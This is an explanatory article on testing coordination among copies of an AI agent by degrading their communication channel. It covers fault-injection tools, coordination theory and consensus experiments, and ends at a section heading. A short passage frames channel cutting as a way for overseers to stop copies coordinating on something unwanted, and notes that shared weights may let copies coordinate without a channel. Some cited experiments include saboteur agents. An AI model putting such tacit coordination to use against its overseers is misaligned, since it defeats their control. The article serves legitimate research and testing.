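# Degraded Communication Channels as a Test of Coordination Among AI Agent Copies

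## Copies of an agent and the channel between them

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. It reads a task, then repeatedly reasons in text and calls tools, such as a web search or a code interpreter, until it finishes. Developers often run several agents on one task, and a simple way to do this is to start the same agent more than once. The copies can work together only by exchanging messages. Some researchers deliberately delay, drop or alter these messages, or cut the link for a while, to see whether the agents still finish the task and how they restore coordination.

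Here, a copy is one of several running agents that use the same model weights (the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model responds) or, in work on robots and simulated agents, the same program. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a similar formal definition, in which an agent consists of a base model, a system prompt (the standing instructions that define its role) and a set of tools, and a workflow is homogeneous when all its agents have the same base model. These agents may still differ in prompt, tools and position in the flow of messages.

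Copies share their weights and therefore most of their habits, such as how they break up a task, which option they try first, and how they phrase a request. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) claims that agents on one model also have a highly similar scope of observation, but this holds only if the designer gives them the same inputs. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), the clones that extract facts for a question-answering benchmark have identical prompts, but each reads a different paragraph. For a mathematics task, the same paper instead gives each clone its own system prompt.

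Each copy of an agent has its own context. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines context as the information currently available to the model from its input and retained memory. An hour into a job, two copies have read different files, received different messages and reached different points in the task. A copy's findings stay in its own context until it sends a message or writes to a place the other copy can read. Any such route is a channel, whether it is a network link, a message board or a shared file.

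### Four ways to worsen a channel

Suppose two copies, A and B, receive the same list of twelve files and the same instruction to review every file. A sends B a short message saying that A will take files 1 to 6 and B should take 7 to 12.

Latency is the time between sending a message and its arrival, and jitter is the variation in that time. If A's message takes ten minutes, B may already have started at file 1 and repeated several of A's reviews. Latency also makes information stale, meaning it was true when sent but is out of date when used. For example, A may report file 4 as finished and then reopen it because of something in file 5, while B still relies on the report. Reliable delivery does not prevent this. Hu and colleagues point out that an update can arrive intact after the receiving agent has reasoned from the old state, and that the network's delivery records will not show the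 problem.

Networks carry messages in packets, and much networking software resends missing packets, so agents often experience packet loss only as extra latency. If nothing resends a missing packet, the whole message is lost, and B never receives A's proposed split. B might then review all twelve files, repeating A's six reviews. But B is a copy of A, so it may well propose the same split, with files 1 to 6 for itself. If that message is lost too, both copies review the first six files and neither reviews the last six.

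A partition is a break in communication that splits agents into groups, so that agents can reach others in their own group but not those outside it. With two copies, each is alone. Suppose copies A and B agreed before the break that A would handle the first half of a list of files, ending at file 6, and B would handle the rest. A finishes file 6, hears nothing from B, and cannot tell whether the link is broken or B has crashed. If A goes on to file 7, it may duplicate B's work, but if it waits, half the list may never get done. Jim Gray, a database researcher, described the same problem in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. In his example, the phone line between two computers breaks and each treats the other as down. Both keep paying out money as the one in charge, and their databases diverge. Every partitioned group faces some version of this choice between staying consistent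 and continuing to work.

Corruption changes a message's content between sender and receiver. For example, if copy A takes files 1 to 6 and assigns B files "7 to 12", but the message arrives as "9 to 12", both copies report success and nobody reviews files 7 and 8. Engineers call this a silent failure because no error signal appears when the fault occurs. When no message arrives for a long time, a copy has at least some reason to check.

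Under each of these impairments, an experimenter can study how the copies resynchronize (return to a consistent view of the task) once communication resumes. The experimenter can also study how the copies divide labor when a proposal may come late or not at all, and how they maintain a shared plan, meaning a division of tasks and an order of work that every copy follows and expects the others to follow.

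Experimenters inject faults rather than wait for them because ordinary network failures come at unknown times, several at once, and leave no matching run in which the link held. With fault injection, the experimenter chooses the fault and where it enters, and can repeat the same task without it. Hu and colleagues describe the cleanest form of this comparison, which measures the outcome with a message available and again with the message withheld or delayed, keeping everything else matched. They want the difference for a scheduler that decides which messages should get wireless capacity. The same difference measures how much a group of copies depends on its channel.

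People who run a team of agents need that measurement to know whether a two-second delay makes the job two seconds longer or causes it to fail. People who worry that a group of copies is coordinating on something unwanted also need it, to know whether cutting the link would stop the copies. An old result in distributed computing is relevant to both questions.

### The Two Generals argument

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the two generals problem in 1975, using two groups of gangsters. Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, changed the gangsters to generals. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, retell Gray's version and work out what the generals would have to know before they could attack.

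Two divisions of an army camp on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions win if they attack together, but either one loses if it attacks alone. Their generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured. On this night, he gets through every time. How long do the generals need to coordinate an attack?

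General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A will not attack without knowing that B received it, so B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B has the plan, but B does not know that the acknowledgement arrived, and B can infer that A will not attack without it. B therefore waits for A to acknowledge the acknowledgement. That message arrives too, but A does not know that it did. Each message that arrives tells its recipient what the recipient needed to know, but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

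No protocol can guarantee a joint attack when any message may be lost. Suppose some protocol did. Whoever sends the last message delivered before the attack goes ahead without learning whether it arrived. Since the protocol guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the receiver must attack even if that message is lost, so the message was unnecessary. The same reasoning removes each earlier message until none are left. B would then have to attack without ever having heard of an attack, so no such protocol can exist.

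Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of knowledge. In their usage an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with what the agent has observed, so the word implies nothing about awareness. Write Eφ for "everyone knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. The fact φ is common knowledge, written Cφ, when the whole infinite series holds:

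Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

They prove that in any correct protocol the generals have common knowledge of the attack when they attack. Each delivered message adds at most one level to the series, so no finite number of messages can complete it. Their general theorem covers every system in which messages may stop arriving at any moment and an agent that receives nothing cannot rule out that all its own messages failed. In such a system, a fact is common knowledge at a given clock time only if it would also have been common knowledge at that time had no messages arrived.

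Uncertainty about delay can prevent common knowledge even when no message is lost. Halpern and Moses consider a link that delivers every message either immediately or after exactly ε seconds, where the sender cannot tell which. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so it is never reached. If the delay is always exactly ε and both ends know this, it becomes common knowledge after ε seconds that the message was sent. A shared clock and a time stamp on the message have the same effect, provided that delivery within ε is certain. In a latency test, a constant delay of two seconds is therefore a different impairment from a delay that varies between zero and two seconds, and in theory the variable delay is worse even though its average is lower.

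Borrill (2026), in *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*, accepts these proofs but disputes the usual reading of them. He says they concern systems built on one-way messages, which he regards as a design choice and not a law of physics. If the basic operation were a two-sided transaction that either completes for both ends or does not happen, a completed transaction would itself be common knowledge and the regress would never start. The paper is an early draft by a single author. Its proposal also seems to me to move the difficulty into the link, since something must still ensure that both ends register the completion together. Agents that exchange text over ordinary networks and message boards send one-way messages, so the theorem still applies to them.

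Cutting the link between two copies keeps them from making new agreements with certainty, but they can still carry out a plan they already share. The proof assumes that the generals start without a plan. Halpern and Moses note that information put into the processors before they enter the system can be common knowledge from the start, and that with a global clock it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. If two copies get the same prompt, with a rule that at five o'clock A starts on the odd-numbered files and B on the even-numbered ones, they need no channel to follow it. Shared weights might partly substitute for a shared prompt, since a copy can guess what it would have done in the other's place. Experiments are needed to test how accurate those guesses are.

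### Agreement without certainty

The impossibility result rules out only a guarantee of coordination, so it is consistent with real systems coordinating all the time. Halpern and Moses show that even if the generals need not attack at the same moment, no protocol can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. A protocol can make it highly probable that the other attacks, given suitable assumptions about how messages fail.

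The crudest method is repetition. A sends the same message ten times and then attacks regardless, and B attacks if any of the ten arrives. If each message fails independently with probability 0.3, all ten fail with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But the failures are not independent in a network partition, which blocks all ten messages, so A attacks alone.

Randomized coordinated attack drops that assumption and supposes an adversary who decides in advance which messages will fail. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) analyze an algorithm that Varghese and Lynch published in 1996. With two copies, both agree to exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R. One copy draws a random whole number k between 1 and R, which the adversary cannot see, and attaches it to its messages. In every round, each copy sends the other everything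 it has seen so far. Each also keeps a counter, its information level, which starts at 0 and rises to one more than the highest level it knows the other has reached. After the last round, a copy acts if it knows that both were willing to act and its level is at least k. Otherwise it does nothing.

Suppose R = 10 and both copies are willing. Messages get through in both directions for six rounds, only A's message arrives in the seventh, and nothing arrives after that. A ends at level 6 and B at level 7. Both act if k is 6 or less, and neither does if k is 8 or more. B acts alone only if k = 7, which has a probability of one in ten. The two levels never differ by more than one, so the chance of disagreement is at most 1/R, whatever the adversary chose beforehand. A level also measures nested knowledge precisely. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that a copy at level n knows the starting inputs to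 a depth of n − 1 repetitions of "everyone knows".

No algorithm can do better in this setting. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove this by raising the lower bound on the chance of disagreement from 1/(R + 1) to 1/R. They order possible runs from one in which no message arrives, where a copy must not act, to one in which every message arrives, where it must. Neighboring runs look identical to one of the two copies. The probability of acting has to rise from 0 to 1 along this sequence, and each of R steps can add no more than the permitted chance of disagreement, so that chance is at least 1/R.

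The risk falls slowly, taking a thousand rounds to reach one in a thousand. That is manageable for network software but a lot for agents that have to generate text in each round. However, this adversary is unusually harsh because it can block every message. If at least one message must get through in each round, the lower bound falls to a constant times 3⁻ᴿ, although Lehnherr and Rajsbaum do not claim that the old algorithm is still the best in that case.

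Many channel tests drop or alter messages at random, with no adversary. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (2026) studies this case for deterministic algorithms that run for a fixed number of rounds and are allowed some probability of disagreement. It also cites an older result about corruption. If a channel flips each bit with a constant probability, a large network can still, with high probability, carry out any computation it could have done over perfect channels, with a constant factor of overhead. That result applies to random flips of single bits, and does not cover a fluent message that contains the wrong file numbers.

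The remaining option is to choose a plan that tolerates disagreement. Database sites disagree briefly when they record the same transaction at slightly different times. Halpern and Moses call this interval a "window of vulnerability", which closes once all sites have recorded the transaction. In lecture notes for a systems course at the University of Texas, Dahlin treats the generals' problem as unsolvable and instead solves the related problem of delivering a request at least once. The sender repeats the request until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver may get the request more than once, so this method suits requests that are harmless to repeat.

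Reviewing files is work of that kind. Each copy can finish its own half, then review any file for which it has no completion notice from the other. If every notice is lost, both copies review all twelve files, which doubles the work but still gets every file reviewed. A corrupted notice that marks the wrong file as finished can still leave a file unreviewed, and the rule gives no protection for a task that must be done exactly once, such as sending a payment.

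## How latency, loss, partitions and corruption are injected

A message from copy A to copy B passes through several layers of software. A's model generates the text, and the program around the model puts it into a request addressed to B. The operating system splits the request into packets, queues them and passes them to the network card, and B's machine reassembles the text. An experimenter can inject a fault at any of these points. Faults in the packet queue resemble those in real networks, but software higher up may repair them before B's model reads anything. If the experimenter injects the fault into the finished text instead, it is certain to reach B, but the experimenter has to decide what a realistic fault looks like.

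### The packet queue

The kernel, the core of the operating system, holds outgoing packets in a queue. On Linux, the usual tool for tampering with this queue is NetEm (short for network emulator), which Stephen Hemminger introduced in 2005. Its manual page, *tc-netem(8)*, lists options for delay, loss, duplication, corruption, reordering and limited speed. One line switches on two of them:

```
tc qdisc add dev eth0 root netem delay 100ms 20ms distribution normal loss 5%
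```

`tc` is the Linux traffic control program, and `qdisc add` attaches a queueing discipline, which is a rule for holding and sending packets. `dev eth0 root` applies the rule to everything that leaves through the network interface eth0. `delay` holds each packet for a random time drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 100 milliseconds and a spread of 20 milliseconds. `loss` drops each packet with 5% probability.

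The command affects only outgoing packets. If A's machine runs it, A's messages reach B late while B's replies travel at normal speed, so degrading the link in both directions requires running it on both machines. A bigger problem for agent experiments is that the command affects all outgoing packets. Most agents call their language model over the internet, so it also delays A's model requests and web searches. If the task then fails, the experimenter cannot tell whether the coordination or the model calls failed. To avoid this, the manual describes a filter that sends only the packets for one chosen address through NetEm. If both copies run on one machine, their messages never leave through eth0, so the command does not affect them.

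NetEm also has a `seed` option, which makes its random losses and corruptions repeatable. This helps less with agents than with ordinary programs, because two runs of the same agents rarely produce the same packets in the same order. The same random draws will therefore affect different messages.

### Independent and bursty loss

With `loss 5%`, each packet has a 5% chance of being lost, regardless of what happened to the packet before it. If a message takes 20 packets and lost packets aren't resent, the probability that the whole message arrives is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

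Losses on real networks often come in bursts, for example when a router's memory overflows or a radio signal fades. The Gilbert–Elliott model describes this with a link that is always in one of two states, good or bad. Before each packet, a good link turns bad with probability p and a bad link turns good with probability r. Bad spells therefore last 1/r packets on average, and in the long run the link is bad for a share p/(p + r) of all packets. If the chance of losing a packet is b in the bad state and g in the good state, then

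average loss = b · p/(p + r) + g · r/(p + r)

NetEm accepts these four numbers under the name `gemodel`. With b = 1, g = 0, r = 0.25 and p = 0.013, the average loss is again about 5%, but the losses come in runs of about four. For the 20-packet message to arrive whole, the link must be good at the first packet (probability 0.95) and stay good for the next 19 (0.987¹⁹, or 0.78). The probability of both is 74%, twice the figure for independent loss. A paper that reports only "5% packet loss" therefore omits how the losses cluster, which can change its results by a factor of two.

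The model also fits agent traffic less well than it fits a video stream, because NetEm advances it once per packet rather than once per second. If two copies exchange one short message every few minutes, a bad spell of four packets could last a quarter of an hour, whereas a real radio fade would end before the next message. Cutting the link with a timer is a better way to produce a 30-second outage.

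*Can Realistic BitTorrent Experiments Be Performed on Clusters?* (2010) used published measurements of internet paths, with about 600,000 links in each sample, and 95% of the links had a loss rate below 5%. A 5% loss rate therefore probably represents a poor connection rather than a typical one, though the figures are old.

### Known inaccuracies of NetEm

Jitter in NetEm changes the order of packets. In the manual's example, the delay is 100 milliseconds and the jitter is 75. If one packet is delayed by 100 milliseconds and the next, sent a millisecond later, is delayed by 50, the second arrives first. The receiving machine sorts the packets before the agent sees any text. But its networking software may mistake the gap for a loss, request packets again and slow the connection, so a setting meant to vary the delay can also lengthen it. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) notes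 that newer methods of detecting loss can adapt to reordering, but it did not measure how much they helped its AI traffic.

The manual also shows how to keep packets in order, but this distorts the delay because a packet with a short delay has to wait behind one with a long delay. Zink, Ihle and Menth (2026), in *DPDS*, simulated in-order delivery with a desired mean delay of 10 milliseconds. In the worst cases, the mean was more than twice as long as requested and the jitter was up to 70% too small. They simulated a steady stream of large packets at 100 megabits per second and above. Two copies exchanging text would produce far less traffic, so the distortion in an agent experiment should be smaller.

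NetEm can make each delay resemble the one before it, but according to its manual this "isn't a true statistical correlation, but an approximation." NetEm averages each new random value with the previous one, which reduces variation. Zink and colleagues show that if the previous value has weight α, the variance is multiplied by (1 − α)/(1 + α). With a weight of 50%, a requested jitter of 20 milliseconds would fall to about 12. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* also found that, in Linux 6.1 and 6.17, the bell curve and other tabulated distributions can weaken the requested correlation.

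For agents, which machine drops the packets matters much more than errors of a few milliseconds. *Can Realistic BitTorrent Experiments Be Performed on Clusters?* points out that when NetEm drops a packet on the sender's own machine, Linux resends it without treating it as a loss in the network. The sender then does not slow down as it would on a bad link, so the test understates the damage. NetEm's manual advises placing the tool on the receiver's incoming side for realistic tests of connection performance.

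### Firewall rules and partitions

The simplest way to create a partition is to add firewall rules that discard every packet from certain addresses. Jepsen, a project that Kyle Kingsbury started to test distributed databases, made this method well known. A typical Jepsen test runs a database on five machines while client programs read and write data. A separate process adds rules that split the machines into, say, a group of two and a group of three, and later removes the rules. Jepsen then searches the record of all operations for contradictions, such as a write that the database confirmed and then lost. A tester could use the same procedure on the two copies with their twelve files by logging what each copy does, cutting the link, restoring it, and searching the logs for files that both copies reviewed or neither did.

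Firewall rules can also create partitions that don't divide the copies into isolated groups. A rule on one machine blocks messages in only one direction. With three copies, rules can block messages between A and C while both can still reach B. Simple blocking rules cannot delay messages or change their content.

The experimenter also has to choose what happens to a blocked packet. If the firewall discards it silently, the sender gets no sign of what went wrong. If the firewall sends back a refusal, the agent's program immediately gets an error message, and the test becomes much easier.

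A short partition may only delay a message. The sending machine keeps resending unconfirmed packets, waiting longer after each failure, and under the usual Linux settings it gives up only after about fifteen minutes. If the link returns after five minutes, the message can still arrive unless the agent's own program has stopped waiting, but the gap between attempts may by then have grown to two minutes. An experimenter who times how quickly the copies resynchronize could therefore be measuring the operating system's retry delay, unless the log also records when the first message got through.

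### Proxies and container tools

A proxy is a program that sits between two others and passes their traffic on. The e-commerce company Shopify built one called Toxiproxy to test how its software copes with bad connections. The experimenter gives A the proxy's address in place of B's, and the proxy can then add delay and jitter, limit the speed, close the connection after a set number of bytes, or stop passing data altogether. Because only the traffic between A and B goes through the proxy, no filter is needed to keep A's calls to its model unaffected.

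Toxiproxy cannot drop individual packets, because it receives A's data over one connection and sends it to B over another, and the operating system repairs any packet loss on each. For the same reason, its jitter does not reorder data. Its standard faults do not rewrite text either, and if A and B encrypt their traffic, changing bytes in the proxy would only make the connection fail. *When Should I Use Network Emulation?* (2010) warns that emulators running as ordinary programs time packets less accurately than those in the kernel, where precision is close to a nanosecond, but agents that take seconds to respond do not need that precision.

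Larger deployments often run each agent in a container, an isolated package of software, and use Kubernetes to manage the containers across many machines. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes Chaos Mesh, an open-source tool that injects faults into a Kubernetes cluster. It can disrupt the network, file access and clocks, and it can stop whole pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes starts and stops together. Its network faults use the same kernel functions as NetEm and the firewall, so they have the same limits.

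The other kinds of fault are also useful for testing copies. File faults can affect a shared file that the copies use as their channel. Clock faults can disrupt a plan that needs no channel, such as both copies starting on their own files at five o'clock. An experimenter can also stop B's pod in some runs and cut B's link in others. The two situations look the same to A during the outage, but a disconnected copy comes back with its context intact and perhaps some finished work, while a restarted one comes back with only what it saved.

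Chaos Mesh is a tool for chaos engineering, which Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri (2025) define in *CHAOSEATER* as injecting specific failures into a distributed system and observing how it behaves, so that engineers can improve it. Engineers usually begin by defining normal behavior, which for the two copies might be that every file gets exactly one review. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* notes that these tools check whether a system withstands a fault but do not measure how an agent responds to it. Its own framework scores the agent's response, but that agent repairs a faulty cluster, and the faults do not affect messages between copies.

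### Why a packet fault is not a message fault

Most agent programs send messages over TCP (Transmission Control Protocol). TCP numbers the data it sends and resends whatever the receiver does not confirm. It delivers the data complete and in order, or reports a failed connection.

Without resending, the 20-packet message with 5% independent loss arrives whole 36% of the time. If TCP resends each missing packet once, a packet is lost only when both attempts fail, which has probability 0.05², so the whole message arrives with probability 0.9975²⁰, or 95%. A second round of resending raises this to 99.75%. B's model then receives exactly the same words as on a perfect link, but later. The delay is often about one round trip, because later packets reveal the gap. If the last packet is lost, no later packet can reveal the gap, and the sender may have to wait for a timer.

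A message of 20 packets is fairly long, at around 29,000 bytes or roughly 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A short proposal such as "I take files 1 to 6" fits into one packet, so it would arrive 95% of the time even without TCP. The same rate of packet loss therefore affects long reports much more than short instructions.

Corrupted data rarely reaches the receiving program either. Each TCP packet carries a checksum, a number computed from its content. The receiver recomputes this number and discards the packet if the two differ. NetEm's `corrupt` option flips a single bit, which the checksum always detects. TCP then resends the discarded packet, so corruption, like loss, appears as delay. NetEm therefore can't reliably change "7 to 12" to "9 to 12" in a message sent over TCP.

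Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how network faults translate into message faults in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They ran teams of language-model agents 3,780 times, with a fault somewhere in the lower layers of the network in 3,600 runs and no fault in the other 180. In each run they recorded which symptoms reached the receiving agent's program, such as late delivery, a timeout, a missing message or altered content. No symptoms reached it in 36.0% of the faulted runs.

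A fixed delay led to late delivery in 58.3% of runs and to a timeout in 41.7%, and jitter led to each about half the time. These shares depend on how long the delays were and how long the programs waited, so they are not general rates. The same fault can still have different effects in other systems. Timeouts also followed packet loss, temporary partitions, reset connections, packets too large for the link, and receivers that stopped accepting data, so an agent that knows only that a message timed out cannot infer the cause.

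In the runs with corrupted packets, no agent accepted a corrupted message, and most of these runs showed no symptoms. Duplicated packets did not produce duplicated messages. Messages were duplicated when a program got no answer and resent its request, because TCP treats the repeated request as new data. This matters for tasks that the copies must do exactly once. If B has made a payment but its confirmation is late, A's program may resend the order, and B then receives two valid orders.

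Zhou and colleagues do not name the tool they used to inject these low-level faults, and they say that some hardware faults were beyond their test equipment. But their results match what TCP and checksums should do and do not depend on which model the agents use, so the results should also hold for identical copies.

### Latency and the length of a turn

Network engineers measure delays in milliseconds, but agents work in turns, in which the model reads its input, reasons and acts. A model that generates 50 tokens per second needs ten seconds for a turn of 500 tokens, so a delay of 100 milliseconds adds only 1%.

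A short delay rarely changes when an agent reads a message if the agent reads only between turns. Suppose that B takes ten-second turns without a break and that A sends its message at a random moment. A delay of 100 milliseconds then matters only if B starts a turn during the delay, which has a probability of 1%. With a delay of five seconds, B reads half of all messages a turn late, and with ten seconds or more, it reads all of them at least a turn late.

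By this measure, some published settings are mild. *NetMCP* (Li, Du and Huang, 2025) simulates network conditions for an agent that chooses among tool servers, which are programs that offer it functions such as web search. Its good connection has a latency of about 30 milliseconds and its slow one about 350, and it represents an outage by raising the latency to 1,000. These settings suit a study of how to pick a responsive server. Between two copies with ten-second turns, however, a latency of 1,000 milliseconds would delay one message in ten by a single turn, which is much milder than a real outage.

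Small delays can add up, though. Opening a new encrypted connection takes several exchanges before any of the message can travel, and the delay applies to each one. If A needs twenty short exchanges with B to agree on a plan, the delay applies to each of those too.

Making copies act on stale information usually requires delays of several seconds or minutes. NetEm can impose them, but it normally holds only 1,000 packets and drops the rest. With a ten-second delay, any link carrying more than 100 packets per second would exceed that limit, and a test meant to measure only latency would silently lose packets too. It is easier to delay the messages in the agent software itself.

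### Intercepting whole messages

An interceptor is code that sits between the program that produces a message and the program that reads it. It acts before TCP starts or after TCP has finished its repairs, so the lower network layers don't undo the fault. It can drop one chosen message, delay it by exactly three turns, deliver it twice, replace it with an older one, or change "7 to 12" to "9 to 12".

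Zhou and colleagues built an interceptor for their main experiments. They treat a message as a record with a sender, receiver, task, round number, time and text. The interceptor takes this record and the state of the message queue, and returns a changed version of both. It does not touch the agents' reasoning, tools or calls to the language model. In runs without a fault, the same code returns messages unchanged, so the extra software cannot explain a difference between runs with and without faults.

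They also checked that each planned fault had occurred, and excluded 318 of the 16,200 runs because it had not. A run can end before it reaches the chosen message, for example because an agent fails earlier, and counting such a run as a success or failure under the fault would make the result less accurate. Of the remaining 15,882 runs, 80.2% ended in task failure. The teams in these runs had fixed roles and passed messages along set routes, so the agents could not reorganize around a lost message.

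*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a program that wraps an existing team of agents at points the user marks, where it records what passes through and can inject faults. In its example, a planner makes one model call and sends a short plan to a coder, which makes a second call and writes the answer. Because only one message passes between the two agents, it is easy to see which fault caused which error. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) covers 15 types of fault, both within and between agents.

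However, an interceptor's faults may be unrealistic, because it produces whatever its developer writes, while NetEm's losses at least pass through real networking software. A message with three missing fields may be a common fault or a rare one, and researchers cannot tell which from the experiment. The developer must also find every route between the copies, since code that watches only direct messages will miss a message sent through a shared folder.

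Some researchers simulate a channel's effects instead of using a real channel. *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026) runs agents in three simulated zones and computes how long each message takes. Each message has a set probability of failing, in which case it takes a fixed ten seconds. Otherwise, the time is a randomly varying base delay plus a transmission time that depends on the message's length. On the worst link, the failure probability is 3%, the base delay is 500 milliseconds and the speed is 10 tokens per millisecond. A message of 2,000 tokens normally takes about 0.7 seconds on that link, but failures raise the average to almost one second.

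In this simulation, "3% loss" means that 3% of messages fail. This is far harsher than 3% loss in NetEm, where 3% of packets would be dropped and TCP would resend nearly all of them. Li and Du also set the loss rate to 100% on every link to one zone, which amounts to a partition. Their system responds by giving the same job to several agents at once and using one of the results. These agents do not coordinate with each other, so the experiment tests redundancy rather than cooperation between copies.

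### Faults between an agent and its model

A copy also depends on the connection to the server that runs its model. AgentChaos, which Tan and colleagues released in 2026, injects faults into this connection. According to the project's web page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the tool intercepts the model's responses in the software library that sends web requests, so the agent's own code needs no changes. There are six basic faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty response, a response cut off at 30% of its length, garbled characters, and the wrong format. Each can affect either the text or the tool calls in a response, and can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls, or at random on 30% of calls. That makes 48 combinations, and 17 special cases bring the total to 65.

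The developers tested these faults on five agent systems with four language models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by 49 percentage points for MapCoder, whose agents work in sequence, and by 18 to 24 points for the other three multi-agent systems. Cut-off responses did the most harm because agents often accepted them as complete, whereas they could notice a server error and retry.

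The project page's HumanEval table only partly supports its claim that the systems rank in the same order for all four models. The page concludes from this ranking that a system's structure, not the model's capability, determines its robustness. In the table, MapCoder loses the most with every model, but the order of the other three systems changes. One of them, built on debate between agents, loses more than the other two with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less than both with GPT-5.2.

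AgentChaos injects faults into model responses, not into the channel between copies. Some of these faults may have effects similar to channel faults, since a cut-off response from copy A's model may well become a cut-off message to copy B. But they also harm A's own work, because A continues from the damaged text. When a message is damaged between A and B, A still has the correct version and can resend it if B asks. AgentChaos cannot measure how much resending helps.

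*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) is a doctoral research plan to inject a wider range of disruptions, including communication delays and agent failures, into teams of language-model agents. Owotogbe would start with controlled experiments and then work with the consulting firm Deloitte, measuring response times, error rates and how many faults the teams detect. When he wrote the plan, he had reviewed the literature on chaos engineering and begun to study open-source tools, but had not yet run an experiment on agents. He expected to finish in December 2028.

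## How copies coordinate over a perfect channel

Copies of an agent often fail to coordinate even when every message arrives intact. If a group fails over a degraded channel, the degradation may therefore explain only part of the failure, or none of it. To find out how much it explains, the experimenter has to know how the same copies perform when the channel works.

### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of one model can agree on a number. No copy has a stake in which number is chosen, which makes this one of the easiest things to ask of a group. Each copy starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposes a number, sends it to all the others with a short justification, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the copies vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.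 The group succeeds if all copies then hold the same number and that number is one of the starting values. The simulated network delivers every message, and all copies move to the next round at the same time.

An ordinary program could win this game in two rounds. Every copy would send its starting number, and then each would adopt the lowest number on the list. The language models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs without saboteurs. Success fell from 46.6% with 4 copies to 33.3% with 16. (Berdoz and colleagues report 600 runs in total but 25 per configuration, and the 12 configurations they describe would make only 300, so it is unclear how many runs lie behind each percentage.)

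Most of the failed groups ran out of rounds, and few settled on a wrong number. In a channel test, a group that loses messages is also likely to run out of rounds, so a timeout alone does not show whether the channel caused it.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Some prompts warned that the network might contain malicious agents, although it contained none. Agents running the larger of the two models agreed in 75.4% of runs without this warning and in 59.1% with it, and the warning roughly doubled the time to agreement. Telling copies that their link may lose messages could cause a similar drop even if no messages are lost, so the runs with a perfect channel need the same warning as the runs with a degraded one.

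When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four real saboteurs to eight honest copies, the groups succeeded even less often, again mostly because they ran out of time.

The models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, are small by current standards, with about 8 and 14 billion weights. The larger one succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%, so the overall 41.6% is an average of two very different results, not a general rate for language models. Stronger models did much better at a similar task in an earlier benchmark, *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025). Groups of 4 to 16 copies had to agree on either 0 or 1, although each copy could exchange messages only with its neighbors in a network. Five of the ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in at least 99% of runs. Choosing between two values is easier than choosing among sixteen, but I still expect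 a current frontier model to do far better than 41.6% in the game with numbers.

### Agreement from fewer messages

Even weak models can agree more often if software limits what they read. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights. From classical work on distributed systems, they added a type of filter that engineers designed to protect against saboteurs who send extreme values. In each round, the filter sorts the numbers a copy has received, deletes the f lowest and the f highest, and passes the rest to the model.

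The filter also seemed to help when there were no saboteurs. With f = 6, which leaves only the middle few numbers, success rose from 60% to 100%. But each figure comes from only ten trials, and if the filter had no effect, a gap this large would turn up in about 9% of comparisons. Unfiltered groups without saboteurs scored between 70% and 90% in other batches of ten with different settings, so the 60% may be low by chance. The evidence is stronger with saboteurs present, where the same filter raised success from 30% to 100% with two saboteurs and from 20% to 100% with four. But these saboteurs pushed toward the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers.

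Anand and Pappas counted a run as a success if all honest copies held the same number at the end. The number did not have to be a starting value, and the copies did not have to vote to stop. Anand and Pappas's percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues.

The filter discards messages that arrived correctly, yet agreement improves, so losing messages does not necessarily make a group worse. When every copy hears from every other, all the filters delete nearly the same numbers and the copies still read nearly the same list, whereas random loss on a bad link would leave each copy with a different list.

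Partial communication seemed to reduce agreement in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026). For most of the open models, groups whose agents could talk to only some of the others agreed less than groups that could not talk at all, although the difference was statistically significant only for some network shapes. The agents' competing preferences gave them reasons to disagree, which copies working on one task usually lack.

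Agreement can also be temporary. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a majority for one answer can disappear in the next round, once the agents have read each other's reasoning. They used a mix of models, which differed greatly in how easily they changed their answers. On 100 questions from a general knowledge test, Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer 64 times after an exchange and DeepSeek-R1 only once. Their protocol accepts an answer only after agreement has lasted for a set number of rounds. A test of resynchronization needs a similar rule, or it may count copies as resynchronized because they happened to agree for one round.

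### Dividing twenty subtasks

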